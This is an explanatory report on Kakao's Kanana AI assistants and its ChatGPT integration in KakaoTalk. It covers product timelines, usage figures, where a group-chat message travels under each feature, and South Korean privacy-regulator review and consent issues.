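# Kakao's Kanana assistant and the AI features in KakaoTalk

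## Telling the products apart

Kakao is a South Korean internet company whose main product, the messaging app KakaoTalk, launched in March 2010 and has about 50 million users in a country of roughly 52 million people. Since 2024 the company has used the name Kanana for almost everything it makes with AI. In a press release of 22 October 2024, Kakao (2024) introduced the word as a blend of "Kakao", "native" and "natural", and announced that its main models, new services and internal AI teams would carry the name. This makes the products easy to confuse. "Kanana" in a headline can mean a separate messaging app that closed in October 2026, a KakaoTalk feature that summarises unread messages, an assistant that runs on the phone, or one of the underlying language models. KakaoTalk also contains ChatGPT, made by the American company OpenAI.

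An assistant in KakaoTalk deserves more attention than another standalone chatbot because so many South Koreans already hold their family, school and work conversations there. People who dislike a new feature cannot easily leave without losing touch with the people they talk to there. A chatbot in its own app receives what its user types, but an assistant in a group chat can also work on what everybody else wrote, including people who may never have wanted an assistant. KakaoTalk also handles gifts, bookings and payments, so people can ask an assistant there to do things that cost money.

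### The Kanana app, May 2025 to October 2026

Kakao announced the Kanana app in October 2024 as a product separate from KakaoTalk, and opened a closed beta (a test release for a limited number of users) on 8 May 2025. People could download the beta from the App Store or Google Play, and Kakao admitted them in order of registration. The company promised updates about every three weeks and an official version once the service was good enough (Kakao, 2025).

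The app had two assistants, which Kakao called "AI mates". Nana was the personal assistant and worked in both private and group chats, while Kana served the group. In Kakao's 2024 description, Nana could draw on a user's group chats, for instance to remind them of a conference date and what to bring, but Kana's memory was limited to conversations in group chats where it was active.

In Kakao's example of a running club, Kana could detect that members were discussing an upcoming marathon, add the race to the schedule and send reminders. It could also recommend new routes and post occasional event updates if members asked for them. "Whisper mode" let a member consult Nana in the group chat without the others seeing, so somebody who joined late could get a summary of the conversation. Users also chose a personality for their assistant, such as "like an expert" or "like a teenager", or wrote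 their own description of how it should talk.

Two reporters tried the app in its first week. In The Asia Business Daily's *Tried Kakao AI "Kanana"*, a reporter and another user discussed seeing a film in Hongdae, a district of Seoul, and the reporter then asked Kana for a cinema near the meeting place. Kana kept track of the conversation between questions. It listed cinemas around Hongdae and, when the reporter asked about dinner, suggested a nearby pasta restaurant with a summary of its reviews. It did much worse on current film listings. Kana recommended films that had already left cinemas, did so again when the reporter asked for the latest action films, and found nothing for a named cinema.

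The other test, Korea JoongAng Daily's *Kakao launches AI app Kanana, but road ahead may be rocky* (2025), had a similar result. The reporter and an acquaintance planned a Saturday meeting and moved it to an indoor shopping mall because of rain. Nana retrieved the final plan correctly, though it confused Saturday with Sunday in a summary. When asked who the Democratic Party's presidential candidate was, it gave 2027 as the year of the next election, which was less than four weeks away. When asked for Kakao's first-quarter results, it returned those of 2024. Kakao had published the new results that same day, so this mistake is easier to excuse than those about the election and the films.

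Two reporters' tests show that the early app used the current conversation fairly well but had outdated information about the world. The reporters tried only a handful of prompts, too few to establish an error rate, and no outside group appears to have measured one.

Kakao then redesigned the app twice. The first redesign, on 2 October 2025, reduced the opening screen to three tabs and added voice conversation, image generation and five "special mates". The Asia Business Daily's *Kakao Updates Kanana App, Simplifies Initial Screen to Three Tabs* listed the mates as tarot, saju (traditional Korean fortune-telling), personal challenges, study coaching and insurance advice. Kakao put Nana and the special mates on the home tab and moved group chats, the app's original purpose, to the second tab.

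The December update let users register their interests so the app could tailor its answers and suggestions. It also added AI Studio, which made group pictures of up to six people in styles such as "romance fantasy" and Christmas. A more useful addition was the web search mode, which The Asia Business Daily reported in *Kakao Unveils New Kanana Update*. This mode directly addressed the outdated answers of May, but users had to press the "+" button to turn it on.

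Kakao never released an official version of the Kanana app, which ran for about 17 months. On 15 September 2026 the company told users that the app and its PC version would close on 15 October, and gave them until 14 October to save their data. According to 박 (2026), in *카카오, '카나나' 앱·PC 서비스 10월 15일 종료*, Kakao said that the AI market was changing fast and that it wanted to end its experiment with an independent app and move the technology and user feedback into its other AI services. 유 (2026), in *카카오, AI 앱 '카나나' 내달 15일 종료···카카오톡 중심 AI로 전환*, quoted the closing notice, which described the app as a beta service.

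The size of the app's audience is unclear because no download or active-user figures have surfaced. From the first day, conversations worked only between members, so anyone who wanted Kana in a group chat had to persuade the whole group to install a second messenger. Oh Dong-hwan, an analyst at Samsung Securities, told Korea JoongAng Daily at the launch that it was hard to find a compelling reason to adopt the app. A Kakao spokesperson replied, in effect, that the company had never aimed for tens of millions of monthly users.

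### The features inside KakaoTalk

The closure left the AI in KakaoTalk itself untouched. Kakao had presented most of it in September 2025, at its annual developer conference.

Kanana Summary came first and was released in two parts. KakaoTalk version 25.8.0, which Kakao (2025) began to roll out on 23 September, let users record KakaoTalk calls and get a transcript and a summary. Summaries of unread text messages followed in late October. Users have to enable them, and they cover one chatroom at a time. According to the Asia Business Daily's *'AI Summarizes Unread Messages' KakaoTalk Update... ChatGPT Service Launches on the 28th*, a room must have at least five unread messages and have received messages within the past 24 hours. According to Jo (2025), in *AI Now Summarizes Even Unread Messages... KakaoTalk Introduces 'AI Summary'*, it must have at least five unread messages that all arrived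 within the past 24 hours. A room with four older unread messages and one new one would therefore qualify only under the first version. Kakao shows the current rule in a tooltip in the app and has said that it may change.

Kanana in KakaoTalk follows a conversation and offers help before anyone asks, with calendar entries, reservations, purchases or looking up facts. It uses a small Kakao model that runs on the phone, which each user must download first. Kakao took applications for a closed beta from 23 September 2025 and gave selected applicants access from mid-October, on iPhones only.

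Kakao's chief executive, Chung Shin-a, presented the results of that beta to investors on 12 February 2026. The Asia Business Daily's *[Conference Call] Kakao* reports that more than 80% of the people invited completed the download, and about 70% of the testers were still using the service. They used schedule reminders and briefings most. These are good numbers for a feature with such an awkward first step, but the testers were volunteers who had applied to take part. Ordinary users, who did not ask for an assistant that speaks first, may well be less patient with it. The report also does not include the number of testers or the period over which Kakao measured retention. If the 70% refers only to people who finished the download, a little over half of those invited remained.

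Chung said on the same call that the beta would end and the full release for iPhone and Android would follow in the first quarter of 2026. The exact release date is unconfirmed. In September, 박 listed Kanana in KakaoTalk among the services in operation, and 정 (2026), in *[IT돋보기] 카톡에 말하면 라이언 AI가 대답⋯12월 제한적으로 시범 운영*, did the same in October.

ChatGPT for Kakao opened on 28 October 2025. Users can open it from a button at the top of the chat tab, or tap a message in a conversation and ask ChatGPT about it. They can log in with an existing OpenAI account, create a new one through a Kakao account, or use it without logging in (Kakao, 2025). Free users face limits, as they do in the ordinary ChatGPT. Unlike the ordinary ChatGPT, it includes Kakao Tools, an agent that connects it to Kakao's own services, which at launch were maps, bookings, gifts and the music service Melon. For example, if a user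 asks for places that sell croffles (croissant dough baked in a waffle iron) near a certain Seoul station, Kakao Tools calls up KakaoMap and returns locations.

Until June 2026, ChatGPT was available only on its own screen, and users had to bring its answers back to the chatroom themselves. On 16 June, Kakao launched a ChatGPT chatbot that answers inside chatrooms (Kakao, 2026). Users open the menu of a one-on-one or group chat, choose "Chatbot" and add ChatGPT. They can then type "@ChatGPT" and a question to get an answer in the chat. The chatbot accepts only text but can generate images, and a "See More" link under each answer opens ChatGPT for Kakao. Of all these features, it is the closest to what Kana did in the Kanana app, but it doesn't require users to install another messenger.

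The newest product, Kanana Space, is still a plan. Kakao showed it on 13 October 2026 as an assistant for the whole of KakaoTalk. Lee (2026), in *Kakao unveils Kanana Space as KakaoTalk expands into AI interface*, reported that the user opens it by swiping the screen with two fingers anywhere in the app, and can then have it find information in conversations, organise unread messages, manage a schedule or change settings. It takes speech as well as text, and Kakao's lion character Ryan appears on the screen to answer. Unlike Kanana in KakaoTalk, it starts only when the user calls it.

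Kakao wants Kanana Space to handle orders, gifts, bookings and money transfers later. In a company example reported by 정 (2026) in *15년간 세상 연결한 카톡, AI로 확장"⋯카카오, 신규 AI 서비스·대거 공개*, someone asks for bottled water, and the assistant picks the brand from an earlier order, applies any available coupon and prepares the payment. The user would be expected to approve the payment. None of this is open to the public. Kakao will choose testers from applicants for a closed beta in December 2026 and will probably wait for the results before deciding on a release. 박 (2026) confirmed the December plan on 5 November in *정신아 "카카오 AI 전략, 답변→실행으로…12월 '카나나 스페이스' 시범 운영*. As of 5 December, there was no report that the test had begun.

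### How many people use them

Kakao's most impressive figure is for ChatGPT for Kakao. Chung told investors in February that the service gained 2 million users immediately after launch and had since reached 8 million. By May 2026, Kakao was reporting more than 11 million "cumulative subscribers", which would be over a fifth of all KakaoTalk users.

Most of these people are probably not paying. The basic service is free, and the paid plan is OpenAI's ChatGPT Plus, so "subscriber" here almost certainly means someone who has signed up. The count is cumulative, so the 11 million still includes anyone who registered in October 2025, asked one question and never returned. It may also leave out some users, because the service works without a login, but this error is smaller. Neither the February figure nor the May one came with a number of daily or monthly active users, so it is impossible to tell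 whether people use the service regularly or only tried it briefly.

Chung has been cautious about how far AI has spread. *카카오 "AI로 다음 10년도 연결"⋯'말하면 척척' 카톡 AI 비서 12월 시범 운영* (정, 2026) reports that in an October 2026 speech she cited a recent survey in which fewer than 1% of users made active, extended use of AI and only about 20% used it even for ordinary chat. Kakao's own target is far higher, with at least 20 million people using its AI every day by 2030. Daily use is a much stricter measure than the one Kakao has published so far.

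That target belongs to KakaoAI, a company that does not exist yet. Kakao's board decided on 21 August 2026 to split the group in two. According to *카카오, 둘로 나눈다...김범수 "AI 시대 차원이 다른 민첩함 요구⋯구조 재설계* (정, 2026), KakaoAI will take KakaoTalk and the AI, advertising and shopping businesses, and Chung will lead it. The existing company will become KakaoX and hold the group's interests in finance, entertainment and transport. Shareholders vote on 17 December 2026. If they agree, KakaoAI will run all the services described here from 1 January 2027, and its shares will start trading on 27 January. Kakao's shares fell more than 7% after the announcement, and analysts quoted in *Kakao spin-off plan faces lingering investor distrust* (Nam, 2026) wanted to see tangible results from AI. The new company will therefore start under pressure to get people using these features.

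| Product | What it does | Key dates | Status, 5 December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kanana app | Separate messenger with the assistants Nana and Kana | Announced October 2024; closed beta from 8 May 2025 | Closed 15 October 2026; never left beta |
| Kanana Summary | Summarises recorded calls and unread messages | Calls from September 2025; messages from October 2025 | In service |
| Kanana in KakaoTalk | Follows chats on the phone and offers help unasked | iPhone beta from mid-October 2025; full release planned for early 2026 | In service; exact release date unconfirmed |
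| ChatGPT for Kakao, with Kakao Tools | Opens ChatGPT from KakaoTalk and links it to Kakao's services | 28 October 2025 | In service |
| ChatGPT chatbot for chatrooms | Answers "@ChatGPT" questions inside a chat | 16 June 2026 | In service |
| Kanana Space | Voice and text assistant for all of KakaoTalk | Shown 13 October 2026 | Closed beta due in December; no confirmed start |

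## Tracing where a message goes

Suppose five friends share a group chat. Minji posts a plan for Saturday, barbecue near Hongdae at seven, and adds her bank account number so the others can send her their share of the deposit. Junho uses every AI product Kakao offers, and the other three use none.

In an ordinary KakaoTalk chat, Kakao's servers carry Minji's message to her friends' phones whether or not anyone uses AI, so this section looks at the extra reading, copying and sharing that each AI product adds. Almost everything known about this comes from Kakao and OpenAI, plus press summaries of what the privacy regulator approved for the Kanana app. No outside group appears to have checked these accounts by recording the traffic leaving a phone.

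### The Kanana app

To use the group assistant Kana, the friends had to move their chat to the separate Kanana app, where Kakao's servers stored it. Before launch, Kakao agreed with the Personal Information Protection Commission (PIPC), South Korea's privacy regulator, on how it would handle these chats. The Asia Business Daily's *Kakao AI Chatbot 'Kanana' Data Not Stored or Trained by OpenAI* reported the approval in March 2025. Under the agreed design, Kakao's own language model did most of the processing with help from OpenAI's models, but OpenAI could not store anything from the chatrooms. MLex's *South Korean PIPC approves Kakao's AI agent messenger service with privacy safeguards* (2025) described the exchange with OpenAI as "transient". Presumably OpenAI's model returned an answer and kept no copy, though neither article gives a time limit.

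Minji's account number fell under a separate rule. The Asia Business Daily reported that Kakao's own model would process any conversation containing identifying details or sensitive items such as account and card numbers. If OpenAI's models did handle a conversation with personal information, Kakao would encrypt the personal parts first. MLex mentions encryption for account and card numbers specifically. It is not entirely clear from the two reports whether the number could reach OpenAI in encrypted form or would always stay with Kakao's model, but either way OpenAI would not see the digits.

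The Asia Business Daily uses "redacted" in its subheading but "encrypted" in its article. MLex's summary of the PIPC's Korean statement also uses "encrypting", so that is the better-supported word. Redaction permanently deletes the number, while encryption turns it into a code that anyone with the key can reverse. If Kakao alone held the key, OpenAI's model couldn't read the number either way, but encryption would let Kakao put it back into the answer before Junho saw it. Neither account explains who held the key or how Kakao's software found the personal details. "Barbecue near Hongdae at seven" identifies nobody, so it could probably go to OpenAI as plain text.

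This is the design that the PIPC approved before the app opened. The PIPC planned to inspect the running service, but the inspection reported in 박 (2026), *개보위, 사전적정성 검토 서비스 보호조치 이행 점검*, covered six services and the Kanana app was not one of them. When the app closed, users lost access to their chat records. 박's report on the closing notice gives no date for deleting the records from Kakao's servers, so a copy of Minji's message could have remained there after she lost access to it.

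### Kanana in KakaoTalk

Junho has downloaded the small model behind Kanana in KakaoTalk, which Kakao called Kanana Nano when it announced the feature. Minji's message reaches his phone in the usual way, and the model processes it there along with the surrounding messages. According to the Asia Business Daily's *'ChatGPT Now Available Directly in KakaoTalk'... Major Overhaul After 15 Years*, the model runs entirely on the device, without using a server. If that is right, nobody new receives the account number at this stage. But the model does process what Junho's four friends write, including the three who use no AI.

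According to Kakao, the assistant interprets the conversation and sends Junho a message with a suggestion, but Kakao has not published the rule that determines when it does so. A language model can do this by breaking the recent messages into tokens (words or pieces of words) and predicting what should follow them. Developers can train it to produce a structured instruction after a dinner plan, such as "calendar entry, Saturday, 19:00", and "do nothing" after small talk. Ordinary software then turns the instruction into a notification. Kanana Nano probably works along these lines.

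Noh Byung-seok, who leads Kakao's model development, said in an interview with Kim (2026), in *Kakao Bets Big on 155 Billion ‘Kanana’ Units*, that conversation data does not go to the server. He said the model also stores personalised information from the conversation on the device. In his example, someone proposes meeting at Gangnam Station the next day, and the model recommends a place. Junho's phone might therefore keep a note about Saturday's dinner. Noh did not say whether such a note could contain Minji's account number, or when the phone would delete the note.

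Something has to leave the phone once Junho accepts a suggestion:

- A search must send at least the query, for instance "barbecue Hongdae".
- A booking must send the restaurant, the time, the number of guests and some way of identifying Junho.
- A purchase must send the item and the payment, and usually a delivery address.

Kakao has not published a list of the data it sends, so these are minimums inferred from what the services do. None of them requires Minji's account number. The search might happen before Junho taps anything, because a small model on a phone has no data on which barbecue restaurants are open. If a suggestion names a particular restaurant, the phone has probably already looked it up online.

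These transfers matter more as the assistant does more. *카카오톡 AI가 먼저 말을 건다···챗GPT와 다른 길 가는 '카나나'* (유, 2026) reported in September that Kakao was offering free emoticons to attract users to the feature and hoped to make money by connecting the AI's suggestions to orders, bookings and payments.

A hard question can also leave the phone. Noh told Kim that Kakao was adopting a hybrid approach, in which the phone sends a question to a server only if its own model struggles with it, and only after removing all personal information. This qualifies the 2025 description, in which everything ran on the device. The hybrid approach also depends on the phone recognising personal information reliably. An account number is fairly easy to recognise because its digits follow a known format. A message that Minji can't drink on Saturday because of her new medication is much harder, because the medication detail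 is clearly private but doesn't look like an identifier. Kakao has not published its method for removing such details or the method's error rate.

### How the model fits on a phone

Of the small models Kakao released in July 2026, Kanana-2-1.3B is the most relevant to on-device processing. It has 1.3 billion parameters, the numbers a model learns in training. At two bytes each, the usual format for published models, they take up about 2.6 gigabytes of memory. Compressing them to half a byte each, as developers often do for phones, would reduce this to about 0.65 gigabytes. Kakao's largest model has 155 billion parameters and would need about 310 gigabytes at two bytes each, far more memory than any phone has.

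Kakao made the 1.3-billion-parameter model by shrinking one with 3 billion. According to the model card (Kakao, 2026), the company removed parts of the larger network in stages (pruning) and trained each smaller version to imitate a larger one (distillation). Kakao also says in the card that it used no user data to train these models.

A model needs memory for its parameters and for the conversation it is processing. In a standard design, each layer of the network stores two sets of numbers, called keys and values, for every token, so that the model can use earlier tokens when it processes later ones. This store, the KV cache, grows with the conversation and takes up a lot of memory in a long group chat.

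Kanana-2-1.3B saves memory by letting most layers forget. Three of every four layers keep only the last 1,024 tokens, and the fourth keeps everything. At the model's maximum length of 32,768 tokens, the cache needs this share of its full size:

1/4 + 3/4 × 1,024/32,768 = 0.273, or 27.3%

The saving is 72.7%, which matches the figure on the model card. It shrinks in shorter chats. The same formula gives 56% at 4,096 tokens and no saving up to 1,024 tokens, because every layer still keeps everything. Kakao (2026), in a press release about the models, equates 32,000 tokens with roughly 24,000 words, so 1,024 tokens are about 770 words. If the friends write more than that after Minji's message, three quarters of the layers can no longer access it directly, but the rest still can. The press release calls the 72.7% a reduction in "memory usage", which is too generous, because the saving applies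 to the cache and the parameters take up as much room as before.

Small models perform worse than large ones, and Kakao's own tests show where. One of them, the Berkeley Function-Calling Leaderboard, measures whether a model picks the right software function for a request and fills in the right details. Kanana-2-1.3B scored 69.6% on the "live" part of the test but only 5.5% on tasks that run over several turns. The 3-billion-parameter version scored 17.1% on those tasks. On KoSimpleQA, a set of short factual questions in Korean, Kanana-2-1.3B scored 17.8%. A model like this could plausibly spot a dinner plan and propose a calendar entry. It would have trouble completing a booking while five people keep changing the time, and it would need a search service for almost any fact about restaurants. These limits are a good reason for Kakao to want a server to support the model on the phone.

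Junho's phone may run a different model from this one. Kakao says that its small models serve Kanana in KakaoTalk, but does not specify which version or size. The same family includes a 0.9-billion-parameter model that Kakao developed but did not release. The cache calculation therefore applies to Kakao's published phone-sized model, and the deployed one may have different layers, a different length limit or a different level of compression.

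### Kanana Summary

On Friday Junho has 60 unread messages in the group and asks Kanana Summary to condense them. The feature has to read them to do this, so it also reads Minji's account number. Kakao has announced nothing that rules out the number appearing in the summary, and it has not specified whether the feature runs on Junho's phone or on a server.

The available evidence weakly suggests that KakaoTalk's chat and call summaries are produced on a server. Kakao says that its small models produce them, but a small model can run on either a phone or a server, and is cheaper to run on a server than a large one. The Asia Business Daily listed "on-device AI" and the summaries as separate uses of Kanana models. Kakao also promised call recording to all KakaoTalk users regardless of device, while the beta of its on-device assistant ran only on iPhones. Transcribing a long call is demanding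 for an old phone, so a feature for everyone is easier to run on a server. The shared Kanana name is not enough reason to assume that Kakao's privacy promise for Kanana in KakaoTalk also covers the summaries.

Junho could test whether his phone can generate the summaries itself by letting the messages load, switching the phone to flight mode and asking for a new summary. If one appears, it was generated on the phone. If none appears, the result is less conclusive, because the app might need a connection for some other reason.

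If Minji reads out her account number in a KakaoTalk call that Junho records, the call feature can produce an audio file, a transcript and a summary that all contain the number. Kakao has not said in its announcements where it keeps these records or for how long, nor has it given a retention period for text summaries. These missing details are the largest gap in Kakao's public account of its AI, because the call feature handles whole conversations.

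### ChatGPT for Kakao and the chatroom chatbot

ChatGPT for Kakao involves OpenAI much more directly than the Kanana app did. If Junho taps Minji's message to ask ChatGPT about it, he should assume that OpenAI receives the full text, including the account number. The public descriptions of the service don't mention any step that encrypts or removes such details, or specify whether ChatGPT also receives the surrounding messages.

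OpenAI also keeps a copy. *ChatGPT for Kakao*, an OpenAI help page from the launch period in late 2025, explains that OpenAI's policies and controls apply to "the copy of every conversation that is in ChatGPT", while Kakao's policies cover what Kakao holds. Under the measures for the Kanana app, OpenAI could store nothing, but the headline about that does not apply to this service.

When Junho asks for a restaurant, Kakao Tools receives what OpenAI calls "relevant details" of the request, such as the area and the time. ChatGPT can then show places that take bookings and link to the Kakao page where he completes the reservation. He also completes gift purchases in Kakao's service, so ChatGPT should not need his card number for either transaction. If Junho signs up through KakaoTalk, his new ChatGPT account takes its information from his Kakao account, though the help page does not list which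 fields.

At the launch, the Asia Business Daily's *From Hongdae Restaurant Recommendations to Reservations at Once* reported two settings that affect what happens to the text afterwards, one for saving conversations and one for allowing their use in training. It did not give the default for either, and OpenAI's help page refers users to the general ChatGPT controls. The defaults matter because most people never change them. Junho should check both settings before he asks about anyone else's messages, since Minji has no control over what his account saves.

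The chatroom chatbot makes ChatGPT available inside a group chat. ChatGPT must receive the text of an "@ChatGPT" request to answer it, but Kakao's announcement doesn't make clear whether the chatbot also receives messages that don't mention it. Kakao's examples (the weather, a birthday message, a picture of a seaside) would all work without any other messages from the room. This fits a design that forwards only the request, though examples in a press release are weak evidence about what the software can read.

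The friends could test this too. If Junho writes "@ChatGPT, what time is our dinner?" without repeating the plan, and the chatbot answers "seven on Saturday", it had access to Minji's message. A wrong answer would suggest that it didn't, although the chatbot might have had the message and failed to use it.

The chatbot can mention the person who asked, so Kakao's system must at least keep track of who that was. The announcement does not specify whether OpenAI receives a name or an identifier, or whose history and training settings apply when several people question the same chatbot. Until Kakao clarifies this, it is safest to assume that anything in an "@ChatGPT" request goes to OpenAI and that other messages in the room might.

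### From one chat to all of them

Kakao's plans from October 2026 would change where messages go more than any single product has so far. At its developer conference, the company described a system in which the phone handles the requests it can and passes complex ones to large models, as 정 reported. Noh had already listed for Kim models ranging from 0.9 billion to 155 billion parameters, with simple questions going to small models and requests such as planning a trip to Jeju Island going to a large one. Where Junho's message goes would then depend partly on how difficult his question is, which he can't easily judge.

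Kakao has a financial reason to run AI models on users' phones. Noh said that this costs the company effectively nothing, because it uses the owner's hardware. He also wants to avoid outside models where possible, since their suppliers can raise prices at any time. Both incentives also favour privacy, at least for questions a small model can answer.

The AI would also draw on more of the user's conversations. *"지난주 아내가 뭐라 했더라?"…카카오, 새 AI 비서 '카나나 스페이스' 공개* (안, 2026) reports a demonstration of Kanana Space in which the assistant found a request in the family chatroom to collect a child and suggested a running pace from recent exercise records. Asked what the user's wife had said the week before, it recalled their daughter's birthday and a request to buy a cake. In another example, from *카톡에 "업무 메시지 정리해줘" 요청하니 라이언이 "11시까지 회신해야"⋯12월 시범 운영* (정, 2026), the assistant gathered work messages from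 several rooms and found one that needed a reply by eleven o'clock. To do this, the assistant needs an index or memory that covers many rooms and lasts for at least a week. Kakao has not said whether it would be stored on the phone or on a server.

Project Mosaic, which Kakao is still preparing, underlies this. It would connect a user's scattered memories and experiences and make them available to several AI agents with different jobs. According to 정, the agents would share an understanding of what the user wants, but each would get only the information it needs for its task, within permitted limits.

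In the friends' case, Junho might say a week later, "Send Minji my share of the deposit." One agent would find the amount and the account number in the old chat, and another would prepare the transfer for Junho to approve. Mosaic's rule of passing on only what is necessary would keep the rest of the conversation from the payment agent, but the account number would still have to be passed on. Noh's promise to remove all personal information before anything goes to a server cannot cover a task that requires that information, so Kakao will need a separate rule for such cases.

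The list of recipients could also grow. Kakao also announced Kanvas, a PC service for building agents, and plans to let users share the agents they make. It wants to connect users' agent teams to KakaoTalk in the first half of 2027, and it intends to support agents built with other companies' tools. Kakao has not said whether those agents could draw on Mosaic. If they could, Minji's message might reach software that neither Kakao nor OpenAI wrote.

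## Checking consent and the privacy regulator's conditions

Junho chose to use Kakao's AI products, while Minji only wrote to her friends. What Kakao may do with her messages depends on South Korea's Personal Information Protection Act, which the PIPC enforces, and on Kakao's promises about consent. The PIPC examined those promises before launch for one product, the Kanana app.

### How the PIPC reviewed the Kanana app

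The PIPC used its prior adequacy review, which English-language reports also call a "preliminary adequacy assessment". It appears to be voluntary, since MLex describes it as a process that invites companies to consult the regulator while they develop a service. It runs roughly like this:

1. A company brings the PIPC a service it has not yet launched and explains how the service will handle personal information.
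2. The company and the regulator look for privacy risks and possible breaches of the law, and work out measures to deal with them.
3. The PIPC decides whether to approve the plan, with those measures as conditions.
4. After launch, the PIPC checks whether the company has carried them out.

Kakao applied in December 2024. The PIPC made its decision on 12 March 2025, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Personal Information Protection Commission's assessment of Kakao Corp.'s artificial intelligence service Kanana*, and announced it the next day. The app opened to testers eight weeks later.

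Some of the conditions concerned encryption and what OpenAI could keep, and another required a model that blocks attempts to extract other people's personal details. The rest concerned Kakao's own conduct, requiring its chief privacy officer to set up and run a risk management system for Kanana and to report regularly to the board of directors on the plans and their execution. The reports make it harder for directors to claim later that they weren't told about a problem, but they do little for users, because the published accounts mention no duty to show users the reports.

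The Asia Business Daily calls the condition on training an "opt-out" but then says it requires separate consent from users. An opt-out lets a company use data unless the user objects, while an opt-in requires the user to agree first, so the company could train on the chats of someone who never opens the settings only under an opt-out. The newspaper explains that users who didn't want Kakao to train on their data could choose not to consent. That is an opt-in, provided that "yes" was not already selected on the consent screen.

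The condition covered training Kakao's own models on conversations in the Kanana app. It leaves unresolved what happens when members of a group chat make different choices about training. If Junho agreed and Minji refused, Kakao would have to remove her messages from the conversation before using it, and deal with places where Junho quoted her. The public accounts of the review don't explain how Kakao would have done this.

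### Did anyone check the running app?

The PIPC planned its inspection for after the official launch, but the app never left beta. If the regulator took "official launch" literally, the inspection never became due.

In September 2025 the PIPC published results for the whole programme. It had reviewed 15 services, including Kakao's assistant, according to MLex's *South Korea's PIPC says companies credit pre-launch reviews with cutting legal uncertainty* (2025). Seven had launched and passed follow-up checks on matters such as consent, notice and encryption. MLex does not name the seven, but the Kanana app could have been one of them if the PIPC counted a beta as a launch, since it had been open to testers for more than four months by then.

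The approval is good evidence that the PIPC found the planned design acceptable with conditions, but whether Kakao met those conditions in practice is unconfirmed. The app wasn't among the six services that the PIPC inspected in 2026. That doesn't show whether Kakao complied, because the regulator might have checked the app already or might still have been waiting for an official version.

Participating companies said the review reduced their legal uncertainty, but many wanted the PIPC to disclose more anonymised precedents. Users would benefit from more disclosure too. The PIPC promised to publish review summaries later in 2025.

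### No known review of the AI in KakaoTalk

The March 2025 approval was for the separate Kanana app. Kakao introduced Kanana Summary, Kanana in KakaoTalk and ChatGPT for Kakao months later, and they handle messages differently from the app. ChatGPT for Kakao would not fit the approved design because OpenAI keeps a copy of the conversations. It is unclear whether Kakao has asked for a separate review of any of these features, and the app's approval should not count as evidence that they meet the regulator's conditions.

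The PIPC examined KakaoTalk itself in a separate exercise in 2025. Digital Policy Alert's *Personal Information Protection Commission issued improvement recommendations in investigation into Kakao Talk* dates the resulting recommendations to 24 July and lists four other large apps that were also examined, including those of the search company Naver and the retailer Coupang. Kakao began adding the AI features in September, so this examination could not have tested them in use.

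The difference between the two OpenAI arrangements also affects who is responsible for personal data. In *Lessons Kakao's AI chat assistant provides other South Korean tech companies*, Lee (2025) concluded from the Kanana review that companies using another firm's model must clearly define who is the controller and who is the processor. A controller decides why and how to use personal data, and a processor handles it on the controller's behalf. OpenAI looked much like a processor in the Kanana app but looks more like a controller in ChatGPT for Kakao, so if Minji wanted a message deleted from ChatGPT for Kakao, asking Kakao might not be enough.

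### What the other four members agreed to

The answer is clearest for the Kanana app. All five friends had at least signed up for a messenger whose main feature was an AI assistant, and Kakao could ask each of them separately about training.

Junho can download the model for Kanana in KakaoTalk without his friends doing anything. They have accepted KakaoTalk's general terms, but that is very different from agreeing to let his assistant read their messages. It is also unclear whether KakaoTalk tells them that he has turned it on.

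Kakao promises to get separate consent from "users" whose additional data it wants to collect, but does not say whether that includes the people they talk to. The company's best answer to the other four is probably its claim about on-device processing. Junho's phone already holds the message Minji sent him, and he could search it or copy it into his calendar himself. If the assistant does the same work on his phone and Kakao receives nothing, the company can reasonably argue that her privacy has barely changed.

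This argument is reasonable for a calendar entry, but it is weaker when the assistant keeps notes about Minji, sends a difficult question to a server, or uses her words to suggest a purchase that Kakao hopes to earn money from. People also tell friends things assuming the friends will half forget them, and software that remembers undermines that assumption even if no company ever sees the notes.

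Korean law lets a company collect personal data without consent if it does so to perform a contract, and delivering Minji's message is plainly part of the service she signed up for. The privacy regulator, PIPC, explains in *The PIPA Amendment Bill for AI Development Passed at the National Assembly* (2026) that using the data for another purpose requires either another lawful basis or separate consent from the person concerned, which Junho cannot give for Minji.

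The legal question is whether an AI summary of a group chat falls within the original purpose. Kakao could argue that the summary helps the recipient read his messages, much as search does. Minji could reply that she wrote to four people and never asked for an analysis. There is no known Korean ruling on this kind of assistant, and the answer may depend on whether the summary is made on Junho's phone or on Kakao's servers.

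Training a model on the chats is a much clearer case. Scatter Lab, a South Korean company unconnected with these products, built a chatbot from users' KakaoTalk conversations. The PIPC fined it 103.3 million won for illegally collecting and using those conversations, according to Hogan Lovells' *Class Action Plaintiffs v. Scatter Lab*. Users also sued, and the company appealed a June 2025 judgment ordering compensation, according to MLex's *South Korean AI developer appeals court-ordered payouts in data-breach lawsuit*. The case shows that having access to a KakaoTalk conversation does not give a company the right to train on it, but it is much less informative about an assistant that reads a chat without permanently learning from it.

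Minji has rights too. Chambers' *Data Protection & Privacy 2026* (2026) lists the right to see one's personal data, to have a company correct it, delete it or suspend its processing, and to withdraw consent. But Minji never gave consent, so she has none to withdraw, and she can't ask a company to suspend processing she doesn't know about. A visible sign in the chatroom would help, as would a setting that keeps her messages out of other members' assistants.

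The chatroom version of ChatGPT is better in this respect because everyone can see the "@ChatGPT" requests and the answers, so the friends can at least object or move the conversation elsewhere. Minji doesn't get that chance when Junho taps her message and asks ChatGPT about it on the separate screen.

### The dispute over KakaoTalk's terms

In December 2025 Kakao revised its terms of service to prepare for new AI services and the AI Basic Act. From 4 February 2026, the new terms would allow it to analyse and use records and patterns of how people use its services, and to provide personalised content and advertising. The Asia Business Daily's *Kakao Revises Terms Ahead of AI Service Launch* also reported a clause that would treat users as having agreed if they did not refuse within seven days of that date.

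Some users complained that Kakao wanted too much data and that they could not realistically refuse. Kakao replied that it would ask for separate consent if a new service needed additional personal data. It said the seven-day clause followed the standard terms of the Fair Trade Commission, South Korea's competition and consumer regulator, and that most companies used the same wording.

Kakao also said that its privacy policy already covered the analysis of usage records, and that existing services collected and used them with consent. Kakao intended this to reassure people that nothing had changed, but it also meant that some of the analysis they feared was already happening.

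The complaints turned into rumours around 4 February and spread through YouTube Shorts and other social media. The posts gave 11 February, the end of the seven days, as the deadline for stopping Kakao. Financial News' *If I didn't turn this 'thing' off, will all my personal data* (2026) compared the claims with the terms:

| Rumour | What the terms said | Reported effect |
|---|---|---|
| From 11 February, Kakao will collect usage records without consent | Kakao may analyse usage records; seven days' silence counts as agreement to the terms | Kakao says it must still get separate consent to collect the data |
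| People who refuse the data collection can't use KakaoTalk | The service contract may end if a user rejects the terms | According to Kakao, refusing the data collection only blocks AI services that rely on it, such as Kanana |
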